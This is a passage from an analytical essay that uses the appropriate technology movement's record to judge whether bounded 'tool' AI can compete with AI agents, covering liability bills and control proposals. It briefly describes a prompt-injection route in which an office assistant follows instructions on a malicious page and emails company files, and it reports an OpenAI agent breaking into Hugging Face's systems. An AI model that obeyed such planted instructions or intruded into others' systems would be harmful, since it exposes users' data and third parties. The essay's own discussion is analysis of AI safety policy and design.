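If price were the main obstacle, the cheapest design that worked at all should have done best. Ox carts in southern and eastern Africa are a good test. Local workshops usually built them from the axles, wheels and tyres of scrapped cars, which were in short supply. In the 1970s and 1980s, several organisations designed cheaper carts with wooden wheels and with wooden bearings soaked in old oil. These were better by the movement's criteria, since villagers could make and mend them from local materials without relying on scrapped cars.

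Few farmers wanted the carts. SSATP reports that the wooden bearings wore out very quickly and that the carts were hard to pull. Some Zambians called them "Flintstone" carts, after the cartoon about a Stone Age family. A few lasted more than ten years, but the design never became common.

One rural project in north-western Zambia tried both kinds. When the wooden carts failed, it brought in steel axles with roller bearings and air-filled tyres from the industrial Copperbelt, and local carpenters built the bodies. The imported parts made up 90 per cent of the cost. These carts sold quickly with the help of loans, which farmers repaid by hiring out the carts. The project had to raise its target of one cart for every ten households, because farmers who could move their crops began to grow more.

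The farmers chose the design that did worse on cost, repair and dependence, but their choice makes sense in terms of income. To use invented prices, a $200 cart that earns $100 a year pays for itself in two years, while a $100 cart that earns only $30 a year after repairs takes more than three. The case counts against the simple claim about price. It supports Polak's claim about sales, since the buyers knew what they valued, and the view that many of the movement's devices were poor. However, the project had help that Polak's account leaves out. Besides the loans, it set up depots near the villages to which farmers could bring maize to sell, so they had something worth carting.

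Farmers in Madagascar valued their traditional wooden cartwheels, so wood itself was not to blame. At a 1999 workshop, officials wanted to ban the wheels because their narrow iron rims cut up the roads. Farmers replied that the wheels were cheap, never punctured and lasted ten to twenty years, and that ox carts were the main traffic on those roads anyway. Willoughby's explanation fits both countries well, since generations of cartwrights had adapted the Malagasy wheels to local conditions, while the designers of the Zambian carts had started from the idea that local materials were best.

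Asking people what they want can be misleading. In Sri Lanka, the local branch of Schumacher's group developed a longer bicycle that could carry 100 kilograms and cost about 25 per cent more than an ordinary one. Potential buyers said they would pay a modest amount for such an improvement. The group planned to sell 1,250 of the bicycles between 1994 and 1997 but sold 32.

### A stove that cost 75 cents

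Smoke from cooking fires kills several million people a year, and designing a better stove seems an ideal task for appropriate technology. *Up in Smoke* (Hanna, Duflo and Greenstone, 2016) reports the best test of one, a randomised trial with 2,575 households in 44 villages in Orissa, one of India's poorest states. An appropriate technology institute had designed the stove, which was made mostly of mud and had an enclosed fire, a chimney and room for two pots. In the laboratory it used less fuel and produced less smoke than the traditional kind.

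The stove met all four criteria about as well as any tool could. The cook controlled it. It cost about $12.50, roughly what one person in these households spent in a month. Gram Vikas, a respected local charity, paid nearly all of that, and each household contributed mud, labour and 75 cents. Villagers could repair cracks and clear the chimney themselves. The charity trained them and paid somebody in each village to encourage proper use. Apart from the chimney, the materials were local.

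A public lottery decided which households got their stoves first, so the researchers could compare winners with those still waiting. In the early years, the winners cooked only about 3.5 more meals a week on an improved stove in good condition than the others did, a difference equal to about a quarter of all their meals. By the third year the difference had fallen to 1.8 meals. The winners kept their old stoves and used both. Many did not clean the chimneys, and the new stoves deteriorated.

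In the first year, the main cooks in the winning households had 7.5 per cent less carbon monoxide in their breath, which indicates that they were inhaling less smoke. After that the researchers could detect no difference. They found no improvement in anyone's health and no saving in wood or cooking time, and households with the new stove spent more time on repairs. People still said they were satisfied with the stove. If the trial had lasted only one year, the researchers would have reported a modest success and projected it into the future.

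Hanna and colleagues attribute the gap between the stoves' results in the laboratory and in the villages to the low value that households put on them, as shown by what they did with them. Price cannot explain the gap, since 75 cents kept almost nobody from getting a stove, and neither can organised power, since nobody was trying to stop people from using one. The households' low valuation supports Polak's idea of testing by sale. A charity that had tried selling the stove at its full cost would probably have found out in a few months that demand was weak.

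But the market test has a serious weakness here, because the small children who breathe the smoke do not buy stoves, and a wife who would like one may not control the money. Low sales would show that this stove was a poor way to reduce smoke, but not that the smoke didn't matter. The trial also tested only one cheap design. An earlier trial in Guatemala used stoves that cost $100 to $150, but fieldworkers inspected them every week and arranged repairs, so it could not show what households would do on their own.

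India had already tried the approach on a far larger scale. In the 1980s and 1990s its government subsidised and distributed 32 million improved stoves, many of which lasted less than two years. As with the handpumps, poor upkeep was as much to blame as poor adoption, even though people could repair the stoves with mud.

### Laptops in rural Peru

One Laptop per Child began in 2005 as a plan by Nicholas Negroponte of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to give a $100 computer to every child in poor countries. The laptop ended up costing about $200. It was sturdy, used little power and ran free software, and a child could replace some of its parts with a screwdriver. Each child was meant to own the laptop, take it home and explore it without a teacher's permission, much as Illich would have liked. It did better on user control and repairability than nearly any other computer of its time.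 Scale is harder to judge, because governments bought the laptops and no village school could have afforded a set.

Peru was one of the largest buyers. In a 2017 study, Cristia and colleagues compared rural primary schools that received the laptops with similar schools that did not. The number of computers per pupil rose from 0.12 to 1.18, and pupils used computers much more in class and at home. VoxDev's *One Laptop Per Child* reports no effect on academic achievement or enrolment after 15 months.

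Skills might develop slowly, so Cueto, Beuermann and colleagues (2025), in *Laptops in the long run*, followed 531 schools for ten years. They found no significant effect on academic performance, primary or secondary school completion, or university enrolment, and some evidence that pupils moved through the grades more slowly. An earlier version, *Laptops in the Long-Run* (2024), had reported significant harm to school completion. The change suggests that this result was fragile, but neither version found the benefits that the programme's founders had promised.

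In this case people did use the tool, but it still failed at its main purpose. Children learned to work the laptops, but Cueto and colleagues found that teachers made little use of them in lessons. Like Schumacher's oil refinery, the laptop depended on much that the buyer had not paid for, including suitable lessons and time for teachers to learn them.

More than forty countries took part in the programme, so it did not lack political support. That counts against organised power as a general explanation. The other half of Winner's argument fits almost perfectly, because the programme's founders expected a well-designed machine to change schools more or less by itself. Polak's explanation also fits fairly well. Ministries bought the laptops, so neither teachers nor parents had a chance to turn them down, and the sales were no evidence of the laptops' value in a classroom.

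### The treadle pump

Polak, by contrast, had success with the treadle pump, a suction pump that a farmer works by stepping up and down on two poles, so that strong leg muscles do the lifting. He reported in 2010 that it sold for $25, including the well, and that sales had passed 2.5 million.

The pump meets all four criteria. Families can own one and use it whenever they like, local workshops can make and repair it, and it needs no fuel. The pump seems to show that such tools can spread widely if someone prices them for the people who need them.

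This evidence is weaker than the stove trial's, however. Polak founded the organisation that sold the pumps, the figure is his own, and it counts pumps sold, which is more than the number still in use. He was also judging groups that had competed with his for donors' money and attention. His contrast between tinkerers and entrepreneurs is also too simple. Gunnar Barnes, a Norwegian engineer working for a church-backed aid organisation in Bangladesh, designed the pump around 1980, and Polak's organisation began selling it later. Donors funded much of the marketing, although farmers bought the pumps themselves.

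The pump's success also depended on the setting. A suction pump can lift water only about seven metres, and in much of Bangladesh and eastern India the groundwater is shallower than that. The $25 pump would be useless on a dry African plateau where the water is thirty metres down. Willoughby could therefore cite its success in support of his view as readily as Polak could.

The treadle pump also earns money, which may be the main reason it did so much better than the village handpump. Its owner uses it to grow vegetables in the dry season and can pay for a new seal out of the sales. A shared handpump gives a whole village drinking water, which is worth more than vegetables but brings in no cash, so somebody has to collect money for each repair. The Ambar Charkha earned money, but less than it cost to run.

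SSATP found the same pattern in transport and concluded that profit was arguably the most important factor in whether people adopted a vehicle. Carts and bicycles spread first around towns and markets, where their owners could charge for carrying things. Women in remote villages, who walked long distances for water and firewood, needed vehicles most, but the time saved would not have earned them enough money to buy one. A project in northern Ghana offered women bicycle trailers on generous terms, and later deducted compulsory savings for the trailers from the wages of women working on the roads. Most of the women could not use a trailer because they had no bicycle.

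The main objection to judging tools by whether they sell is that designing for customers produces tools that earn money for people who already have a little, usually men. It does much less for needs that nobody can pay to meet, and the movement existed partly to meet those needs.

### When governments help or obstruct

The cases so far give little support to Winner's point about organised power, perhaps because no powerful group had an interest in whether Indian villagers cleaned their chimneys. His point applies more to small technologies that have become common enough for someone to object to them, or that depend on public money.

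Jakarta once had more than 100,000 becaks, three-wheeled cycle taxis that gave poor people both work and cheap transport. They were affordable, easy to repair, and needed no fuel. In 1972 the city council passed a law to phase them out, arguing that they blocked traffic and that carrying passengers by human effort was degrading. In the early 1980s the authorities confiscated becaks and dumped about 40,000 in the bay. By 1999 about 8,000 were left. Passengers had still wanted them, so price and bad engineering can't explain the decline.

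In Senegal, a government decision had a similar effect, though nobody opposed the tool. A factory at Pout sold many ox carts and farm implements in the 1960s and 1970s, when farmers could buy them on credit. The credit scheme ended suddenly in 1980, sales collapsed and the company went bankrupt. A successor, set up the next year with some state support, continued the cart business, and total sales since 1960 passed 150,000. Many small workshops copied the design, using factory-made axles.

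But some better tools do spread without promotion. Since the 1960s, small workshops in Ghana have been making four-wheeled trolleys from two scrapped pickup axles to carry goods around markets. Nobody knows who built the first one. By 1987 about 10,000 were in use, though they cost more than two-wheeled carts and no government or charity had promoted them or lent buyers money. They spread because an owner could make a living from one. Winner's criticism therefore applies best to tools meant to change society, such as a home windmill intended to replace a power station, and much less to tools that only had to pay for themselves.

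### Failures large and small

Most of these cases are a biased sample. Starkey wrote a book about toolcarriers because they had been so disappointing, and researchers study large programmes like the laptops partly because people have begun to doubt them. The stove trial is the least affected by this bias, because the researchers started it before anyone knew the result and considered Gram Vikas better than the typical organisation running such a scheme.

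The sample also leaves out small tools that succeeded without the movement. SSATP gives rough figures of 14 million working ox carts in India, which carried more freight each day than the railways, and more than 270 million bicycles in China. Both meet the criteria well, but nobody counts them as successes of the movement, because villagers and ordinary manufacturers spread them. Tools that outsiders design for other people therefore have a worse record than small tools in general.

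Judging the movement fairly also requires comparing it with large projects, many of which failed too. After the Second World War, the British government planned to use tractors to clear more than three million acres of Tanganyika, now part of Tanzania, for growing peanuts. The soil was hard, the rain was unreliable and the machines kept breaking. The government gave up in 1951, after losing tens of millions of pounds and clearing only a small part of the land. A single failure on that scale cost more than many small ones. Nobody seems to have counted what share of large and small projects failed by the same standard, so the evidence cannot show that the movement did worse than the development agencies it criticised. It does show that the movement's criteria were not enough to prevent failure.

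### Solar panels and wind turbines

The movement championed solar and wind power when both were marginal. Winner recalls that the American department store Neiman-Marcus offered "His and Her Urban Windmills" for $16,000 each in its 1977 Christmas catalogue, which he saw as a sign that the movement might end as a fashion. Wind and solar power are now among the cheapest sources of new electricity in most of the world, so supporters could reasonably say that they were right but early.

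They have a good case on wind power, up to a point. In Denmark in the mid-1970s, the carpenter Christian Riisager built a 22-kilowatt turbine from cheap standard parts and connected it to the grid. Other small workshops built their own, and owners met to compare breakdowns. Governments elsewhere backed much larger machines. Germany's Growian, a 3-megawatt turbine with a rotor a hundred metres across, started up in 1983 and ran for only about 420 hours before its owners gave up on it in 1987. The Danish makers learned from failures they could recover from and made their turbines bigger in steps, which is how Schumacher thought people should learn.

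The Danes also had political help. From 1979 the Danish state paid 30 per cent of the price of a turbine, on condition that a national test station had approved the design. The subsidy created demand and the condition kept unfinished machines off the market, which dealt with two of the movement's weaknesses. American tax credits made California's wind farms the Danes' main export market. When the federal credits ended in 1985, sales collapsed, and Vestas, which later became the world's largest turbine maker, went bankrupt the following year. The Senegalese cart factory had failed in the same way.

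Wind power succeeded largely by giving up small scale. The largest turbines now produce 15 megawatts, nearly 700 times as much as Riisager's. Each one costs many millions of dollars, and only big companies can build or repair them. Ownership could still be local for a time, and around 2000 more than 100,000 Danish families held shares in wind cooperatives.

Solar power took a different route. The movement mostly built collectors that heat water or air, which a handy person can make from glass, pipes and black paint. The technology that spread is the photovoltaic panel, which turns light into electricity and came out of a telephone company's laboratory and the space programme. Panels cost more than $100 per watt of capacity in the mid-1970s, in today's money, and about 30 cents by the early 2020s. Over most of that period, the price fell by roughly 20 per cent each time the total number ever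 made doubled, so that after n doublings

price = starting price × 0.8ⁿ

Ten doublings cut the price by nearly 90 per cent, but people had to buy panels while they were still expensive. The Japanese and German governments made much of this possible by subsidising owners. Chinese companies then built enormous factories, which now make more than 80 per cent of the world's panels. A thousand village workshops, each with its own design, could not have cut the price this much, because doing so took huge orders for nearly identical products.

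Solar panels are used on a small scale but produced on a very large one. A household can buy a panel, put it on the roof and run it for 25 years without fuel or permission, even if the manufacturer closes. The household can't repair a broken cell, but it can replace the panel as long as China keeps exporting them. Clarke's list included craft industry as well as clean energy, and the two conflicted here because factory production made the panels affordable.

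Polak and Winner each explain part of this history. Public policy created the demand that made solar panels cheap, and once they were cheap enough, they began to sell as the treadle pump had. Pakistan imported about 17 gigawatts of panels in 2024, mostly for households, farms and businesses tired of expensive, unreliable grid electricity. A Pakistani farmer who runs an irrigation pump from his own panels has something very close to Schumacher's £100 technology, although no workshop in his district could have made the panels.

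## Whether bounded AI can compete with agents

Solar panels spread once they cost less than the electricity they replaced. Tool AI has a harder competitor, because agents are improving too and often run on the same models. People who choose a tool give up whatever an agent would have done for them, and if that is a lot, few will keep choosing the tool.

### Time and capability

Gwern Branwen, a pseudonymous writer on AI and statistics, argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that people will replace tools with agents because agents save their users' time and because a system that chooses its own actions becomes more capable.

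The argument about time starts from what people want. Drivers don't want good advice about a route. They want to arrive, preferably without driving. The person who carries out the advice also becomes a bottleneck as the software gets faster. Suppose a job takes an hour, of which a person spends 6 minutes checking and the software takes the other 54. Software that is ten times as fast cuts the total to 11.4 minutes, and checking now takes up more than half of it. If the person's share of the original time is h and the software becomes s times as fast,

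speed-up = 1 ÷ (h + (1 − h) ÷ s)

which can never exceed 1 ÷ h. In this example no software, however fast, can make the job more than ten times as quick until somebody drops the check.

Gwern's main example is high-frequency trading, where programs buy and sell within a fraction of a second and a firm that waited for human approval would always be late. He cites Knight Capital, an American trading firm, to show the risk of trading without that approval. In 2012 its faulty software lost more than $400 million in about 45 minutes, before the staff could work out what was wrong.

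Gwern also thinks that people eventually stop adding anything useful. In "advanced chess", where a person plays with a computer's help, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later they mostly picked among moves that several programs suggested. From about 2007, by his account, human mistakes increasingly decided the games, including slips of the mouse. Chess suits his argument unusually well, since every game has a clear result and the programs are stronger than any person. A nurse who checks a dose suggested by software may still catch errors that the software misses.

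Gwern offers a short proof that an agent can do everything a tool can and sometimes more, because it can always decline to act and just give an answer. He adds that the agent must have had enough experience to learn when acting doesn't help. The proof leaves out price and harm, but he makes a good practical point that a system learns faster if it can decide what to look at next.

Choosing each test after seeing the last result can greatly reduce the number of tests needed. Suppose one of 1,024 successive changes to a program broke it. A system can find the bad change in 10 tests by testing the middle version, then the middle of the half that remains, and so on. If it had to choose all its tests in advance, it would need 1,023. A tool can also respond to results if a person runs the ten tests at its request, but this interrupts the person ten times. This part of the argument therefore partly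 repeats the argument about time.

Many of Gwern's other examples are choices a system makes about its own computation, such as which part of a picture to process in detail or which examples to learn from. Developers of tool-like AI can use these too, because they give the system no power over anything outside it. He has been proved right about training. Companies now improve their leading models by having them attempt tasks with software and rewarding success, which makes them better at answering questions as well as at acting. A developer who refuses to reward a model for its effects on the world, as LawZero does with Scientist AI, gives up part of that gain.

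### Turning a question-answerer into an agent

A model that only answers questions can become an agent without any change to the model. Somebody has to write a short program that repeats four steps:

1. Send the model the goal, a list of available commands and a record of everything done so far, and ask for the next command.
2. If the reply is "finished", stop.
3. Otherwise, carry out the command.
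4. Add the result to the record and return to step 1.

Suppose a clinic's doctor will be away on Friday and the goal is to move her six patients to the following week. The model's first reply is a command to list Friday's appointments. The program runs it and adds the six names to the record. The second reply is a command to find free times the following week. The next six replies are commands to move one patient each, the six after that are commands to send one text message each, and the fifteenth is "finished". The model has only written text, but the program has run its commands, so the clinic's calendar has changed and six people have received messages.

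The clinic can keep control by adding a line before step 3 that shows the command to a receptionist and waits for her approval. The system is then close to Karnofsky's tool, except that it shows her one command and no alternatives. Anyone who can edit the program can remove the line, and the receptionist may well want it removed on a busy day.

Armstrong (2014), in *Tools want to become agents*, considers a tool that has to find the best plan within its owner's resources. The tool is one of those resources, and perhaps the most powerful, so the best plan may be to let it act as an agent, and the tool might recommend that.

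It is much harder to make such an agent reliable. If each reply is right 95 per cent of the time, the chance that all fifteen are right is

0.95¹⁵ ≈ 0.46

If each reply is right 99.5 per cent of the time, the chance of completing the task without a mistake rises to about 93 per cent. This calculation assumes that the model never notices and corrects a mistake, which good agents often do. Auto-GPT, one of the first popular agents, came out in 2023 and often repeated the same steps without making progress. Agents became useful only when developers had better models and had trained them for long tasks. Low reliability therefore kept agents from competing with tools for years, but it is becoming less of an obstacle.

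### How far people let agents act

By late 2026 companies were selling agents to programmers and the general public. According to *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a page on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, companies build agents because users want them and doing so makes business sense. Published figures support this, though they measure different things and some are old.

Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, asked about agents in its 2025 survey. In February 2026 Anthropic published measurements of its coding agent, Claude Code, and of agents that other companies had built on its models. OpenClaw, a free personal agent that runs on the user's own computer and can handle email and calendars, very quickly gained stars from users of GitHub, where programmers share code.

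| Figure | What it counts | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| 31 per cent of developers used agents at work (Stack Overflow, 2025) | People who answered the survey, including occasional users | How much work the agents did, and any growth since |
| New users let Claude Code act without asking in about 20 per cent of sessions, experienced users in over 40 per cent (Anthropic) | Sessions with one company's coding agent | Whether the user was watching |
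| A person was involved in some way in 73 per cent of agents' actions (Anthropic) | Actions by agents built on Anthropic's models, as classified by an AI model | How carefully the person looked |
| More than 100,000 stars for OpenClaw by early February 2026 (GitHub) | People who bookmarked the project | Whether they ever ran it |

The second row is the most relevant to Gwern's prediction. As he would expect, people who know the agent well approve fewer of its steps. But Anthropic also found that experienced users interrupted it more often, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for new users. They seem to have moved from approving each step to watching and intervening. That is still supervision, although it can come too late to stop an irreversible action. Anthropic estimated that 0.8 per cent of actions were irreversible.

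Programming is also an unusually safe area in which to trust an agent. Programmers can test the code and go back to an earlier version, so they lose little if the agent makes a mistake. Letting an agent message six patients is riskier because the messages can't be unsent.

### Where bounded systems do well

AlphaFold, from Google DeepMind, predicts the three-dimensional shape of a protein from the sequence of its building blocks. It does one job and takes no action. In November 2025 Google DeepMind reported that more than 3 million researchers in over 190 countries had used it. Few of the appropriate technology movement's designs reached even 10,000 people, though the AlphaFold figure doesn't measure how many researchers found anything with its help.

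Gwern's argument about time barely applies to AlphaFold. The researcher wanted the shape of the protein, so there is no further step for an agent to take over. Her laboratory work with it may take months, so automating the hour she spends reading the prediction would save almost no time.

Weather forecasting is similar, because nobody expects a forecaster to act on the weather. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts has run an AI model alongside its older physics-based one since February 2025. Member states pay for the AI model, and the centre's staff maintain it.

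In medicine, the law favours bounded systems. The US Food and Drug Administration authorises medical software for a stated purpose, such as marking suspicious spots during a colonoscopy. A company would have a hard time stating a single purpose for a general medical agent. By mid-2025 the agency had listed more than 1,200 AI devices authorised for sale, most of them for reading scans, though some may have few users.

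Bounded systems therefore last where the answer is the product, where the next step is slow, or where a regulator asks what the product is for. But they don't hold agents back. An agent working on a new drug can call AlphaFold, so improving the predictor also improves the agent.

### Many services in place of one agent

Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* suggests that people could have very advanced AI without a general agent. They would use many services, each doing one kind of task, such as translation or engineering design, with limited time and resources. Developing new services would itself be a set of bounded tasks, so progress could speed up without any single system that improves itself.

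Hyland, Jarne Ornia and colleagues propose a similar plan in *Safe AI Should be Bounded and Multi-Agent*, although their components are mostly bounded agents, not tools. Each component has strict limits on what it can see, know and do. The researchers warn against giving one office assistant all three of private data, access to untrusted web pages and the power to send messages. Such an assistant could follow an instruction on a malicious page and email the company's files to a stranger. Dividing these powers among separate components removes the direct route for this attack, though it might still succeed if one component passes the instruction on to another.

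A person or an AI agent has to combine the services. If a person does it, she becomes the bottleneck Gwern describes. If a general agent with access to everything does it, the system has the same dangers as the single agent it was meant to replace. Hyland and colleagues see this problem and want the coordinating agents to be bounded too, with narrow mandates, checks on one another, and a person to consult on dangerous decisions. They do not yet have a tested design.

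They admit that their approach gives less general capability for the same computing, but think the safety is "well worth the cost". Whether customers agree will depend on the task. Hyland and colleagues cite evidence that several agents working together do well on tasks that can be split into parallel parts, such as searching a thousand documents. A single agent may do better when each step depends on all the earlier ones.

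Bounded services are most likely to compete commercially on repeated work. Hyland and colleagues suggest letting a flexible system solve a new problem once, then giving the repeated work to a narrow component whose cost and error rate people can measure. As a hypothetical example, if a general model cost $1 a run and a narrow one cost $500 to build plus 2 cents a run, the narrow one would be cheaper after about 510 runs. A clinic that translates the same kinds of sentence every day would soon reach that number, but a lawyer who meets a new problem each week would never repeat one task often enough.

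### Aguirre's limits on autonomy, generality and intelligence

Anthony Aguirre, a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on the dangers of AI, does not expect the market to choose bounded systems. In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), he proposed laws to stop companies from building what he considers the most dangerous alternative, systems that combine high autonomy, high generality and high intelligence. AlphaFold has only high intelligence. A self-driving car has autonomy and intelligence but does one job. A leading chatbot is general and intelligent but leaves the action to its user.

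The plan would set stricter safety requirements for systems strong in more of the three properties. Developers of systems strong in all three would be liable for harm even if they had been careful. Aguirre would also cap computing at 10²⁷ operations for training a model and 10²⁰ operations a second for running one. Governments can measure computing more easily than intelligence, and very few companies supply the advanced chips.

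A fixed cap soon becomes outdated. Epoch AI estimated that training Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, used about half the computing the cap allows. O'Neill and colleagues report that the computing used to train leading models doubled every five to six months between 2010 and 2024. If that growth continued, developers passed the cap around the start of 2026, and a law enforcing it now would have to deal with models already in use. The cap also limits ability only imperfectly, since developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computing.

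The three properties are also easier to combine than Aguirre's scheme might suggest. A general, intelligent chatbot gains some autonomy once someone connects it to a four-step loop. The scheme partly allows for this by treating a system with two of the properties as riskier than a system with only one.

*llms as a planning overhang*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, raises a different objection. If governments restrict agents and promote tools, the tools will keep getting better at planning, and whoever then builds an agent can use all of that ability at once. The essay considers the opposite policy of speeding up agents while planning tools are still weak. That policy is much less relevant now that agents are common, but the objection still applies to any ban that is likely to be temporary.

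### Microsoft's draft code

In September 2026 Microsoft published a draft of its *Humanist AI Code of Conduct*. Revell (2026), in *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*, reports that it is 37 pages long and will guide model development from 2027. In an interview for Reuters' *Microsoft Drafts Code Of Conduct To Keep Its AI Under Human Control* (2026), Mustafa Suleyman, head of Microsoft AI, called it a constitution of sorts for the company's future models.

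The code ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task. A model must accept being shut down, and must fail at a task if it can complete it only by working around the rules. In the appointments example, a model that found the calendar locked would have to stop and report this, even if it could guess the password.

Such a model can still be general and act as an agent, so the code does not require tool AI. It is meant to let the system act while preserving a person's power to stop it, which is part of what tool AI promises. This may be easier to sell than a tool, since the customer gives up only the tasks that the model could not finish within the rules. But Microsoft has so far only drafted the rules, and nobody can tell from a draft whether training will make a model follow them under pressure. The code also covers only Microsoft's own models, while many of its customers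 use OpenAI and Anthropic models through its products.

### Checking the proposals against the movement's record

The explanations for the movement's failures lead to four practical questions. Polak would ask who will pay for the product. The unreliable windmills raise the question of whether it is finished, and the broken handpumps raise the question of who will maintain it. Winner would ask which law or public body supports it. The table includes Scientist AI in its planned role as a guardrail for agents.

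| Proposal | Who would pay | Finished? | Who would maintain it | Rule in its favour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Many bounded services | Buyers of each service | Many services are, but not the means of combining them safely | Each supplier | Approval for a stated purpose, as in medicine |
| Aguirre's limits | Taxpayers, for enforcement | No | Government inspectors | None until legislatures pass the limits |
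| Microsoft's code | Customers who want a model they can stop | A draft | Microsoft | None that requires it |
| Scientist AI as a guardrail | Companies that run agents | No, with first products due in 2027 | LawZero or whoever runs it | Liability for what agents do |

Bounded services are the most likely to find paying customers because people already buy them. But someone who buys a single service doesn't pay to make the whole arrangement safe, so that work may remain unfinished. The guardrail has a more promising market than most safety products because its customers would be the companies that already earn money from agents. Those companies have little reason to buy it, though, if other people bear the losses from accidents.

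Polak's test of sales has the same weakness here that it had with the cooking stoves, because the people an agent harms are often not its customers. In July 2026 it came out that an OpenAI agent had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for others. *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let’s Treat It That Way* (Porcaro, 2026) notes that OpenAI took nearly a week to realise that it was responsible. Sales of agents reflect what they are worth to buyers, but not what such a break-in costs a company like Hugging Face.

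Unless supporters of bounded AI name suitable tasks in advance, they could use Willoughby's defence and blame any failure on a badly chosen task. The cases so far suggest that bounded AI suits tasks that are repeated often, have an answer people can use directly, or would cause serious damage if an agent got them wrong.

Public purchasing could create a market for bounded AI, as the Danish subsidy did for wind turbines that had passed a test. A policy paper that OpenAI published in 2026 includes what critics call a "procurement gate", a condition that companies must meet to sell to the US government. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) objects that the gate relies on methods and documents that don't exist yet. Denmark had its test station before it could enforce its condition. Buyers of AI would also need an agreed way to check that a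 system is bounded. A hospital could start by asking suppliers to show that the software cannot send anything out of the building.

### Developer liability and the draft SAFE AI Act

Liability could make companies take into account the harm they do to outsiders. Porcaro would apply an old rule of American law on "ultrahazardous" activities, under which someone who uses explosives pays for the damage even if he was careful. Weil (2026), in *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short*, proposes three changes that would make companies responsible for what their systems do.

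Whether liability would help tools compete depends on how much harm agents do. Suppose an agent saves its user $5 more per task than a tool does, and the tool harms nobody else. If the agent causes an average of $2 of damage to outsiders per task, its developer can pay for the damage, raise the price by $2 and still win the customer. If the damage averages $8, the customer is better off with the tool. Liability therefore gives tools the advantage only where the harm agents do to others exceeds their extra value to users. That is a good reason to support liability, but it doesn't guarantee that tools will be able to compete.

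Legal liability works badly for the largest disasters, because a company can't pay more than it owns. A 1 in 10,000 chance each year of $10 trillion in damage is an expected loss of $1 billion a year. A company worth $500 billion would expect to pay only $50 million of that, and would take only as much care as that smaller sum justifies. Lawmakers could require insurance or let courts award extra damages after near misses, but no payment can compensate the people a catastrophe kills.

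The draft SAFE AI Act, by the Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and the Republican Celeste Maloy, contains the most ambitious version of the idea in the US Congress. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report in *The strongest AI bills yet* that it would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. This would directly favour tools, since a system that only gives advice takes no such actions. A court might still have to decide who is liable when someone else downloads a chatbot, runs it in a loop so that it acts as an agent, and loses control of it.

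The draft is still far from becoming law. The office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs (2026) announced an outline on 19 November in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*. The release promised civil penalties and emergency powers but did not mention liability to third parties. The sponsors published a full text on 2 December, according to Targeted News Service, and it was still a discussion draft on 4 December. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, so the next one will almost certainly have to take it up. Most of its measures would start 18 months after it became law. At the rate O'Neill and colleagues report, the computing behind leading models would grow about eightfold in that time.

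Other members of Congress want something similar. *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) describes Lori Trahan's CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue developers. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *AI LEAD Act* covers companies that deploy AI as well as those that develop it. According to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*, senators from both parties have called for criminal as well as civil liability. Winner's complaint that the movement lacked a political strategy applies less to supporters of bounded AI, because they have bills to argue for, though none of these bills would require anyone to build tool-like AI.

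### Where the comparison with pumps fails

A village that maintains its handpump has water regardless of what the next village does, and if it neglects the pump, the harm stays mostly within the village. But a company can build a perfectly safe AI tool and still be exposed, along with everyone else, to the agents its rivals build.

Suppose ten companies each run agents that have a 1 per cent chance a year of causing a worldwide disaster, and that these chances are independent. The total risk is

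1 − 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 9.6 per cent

If one company switches to harmless tools, the risk falls to about 8.6 per cent. The company bears the full cost of switching, while the whole world shares the benefit of one percentage point. Even that benefit may vanish if its customers move to the other nine companies and pay for larger agents there. The movement could count each working pump as a small success, but developers could sell millions of copies of tool AI and leave this risk almost unchanged. O'Neill and colleagues conclude that competition and profit push developers in the wrong direction, and that the economy has to change along with the technology. If they are right, supporters of tool AI have to do much more than design a good product.

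The comparison also understates what governments can do. The stove programmes depended on millions of cooks cleaning their chimneys, which no agreement among governments could have ensured. Only a few companies can train the most capable AI models, and they need chips that governments can trace, so an agreement among a few governments could change what those companies build.

That advantage lasts only until a company releases a model's weights, because inspectors can visit a few large data centres but not every computer that holds a copy.
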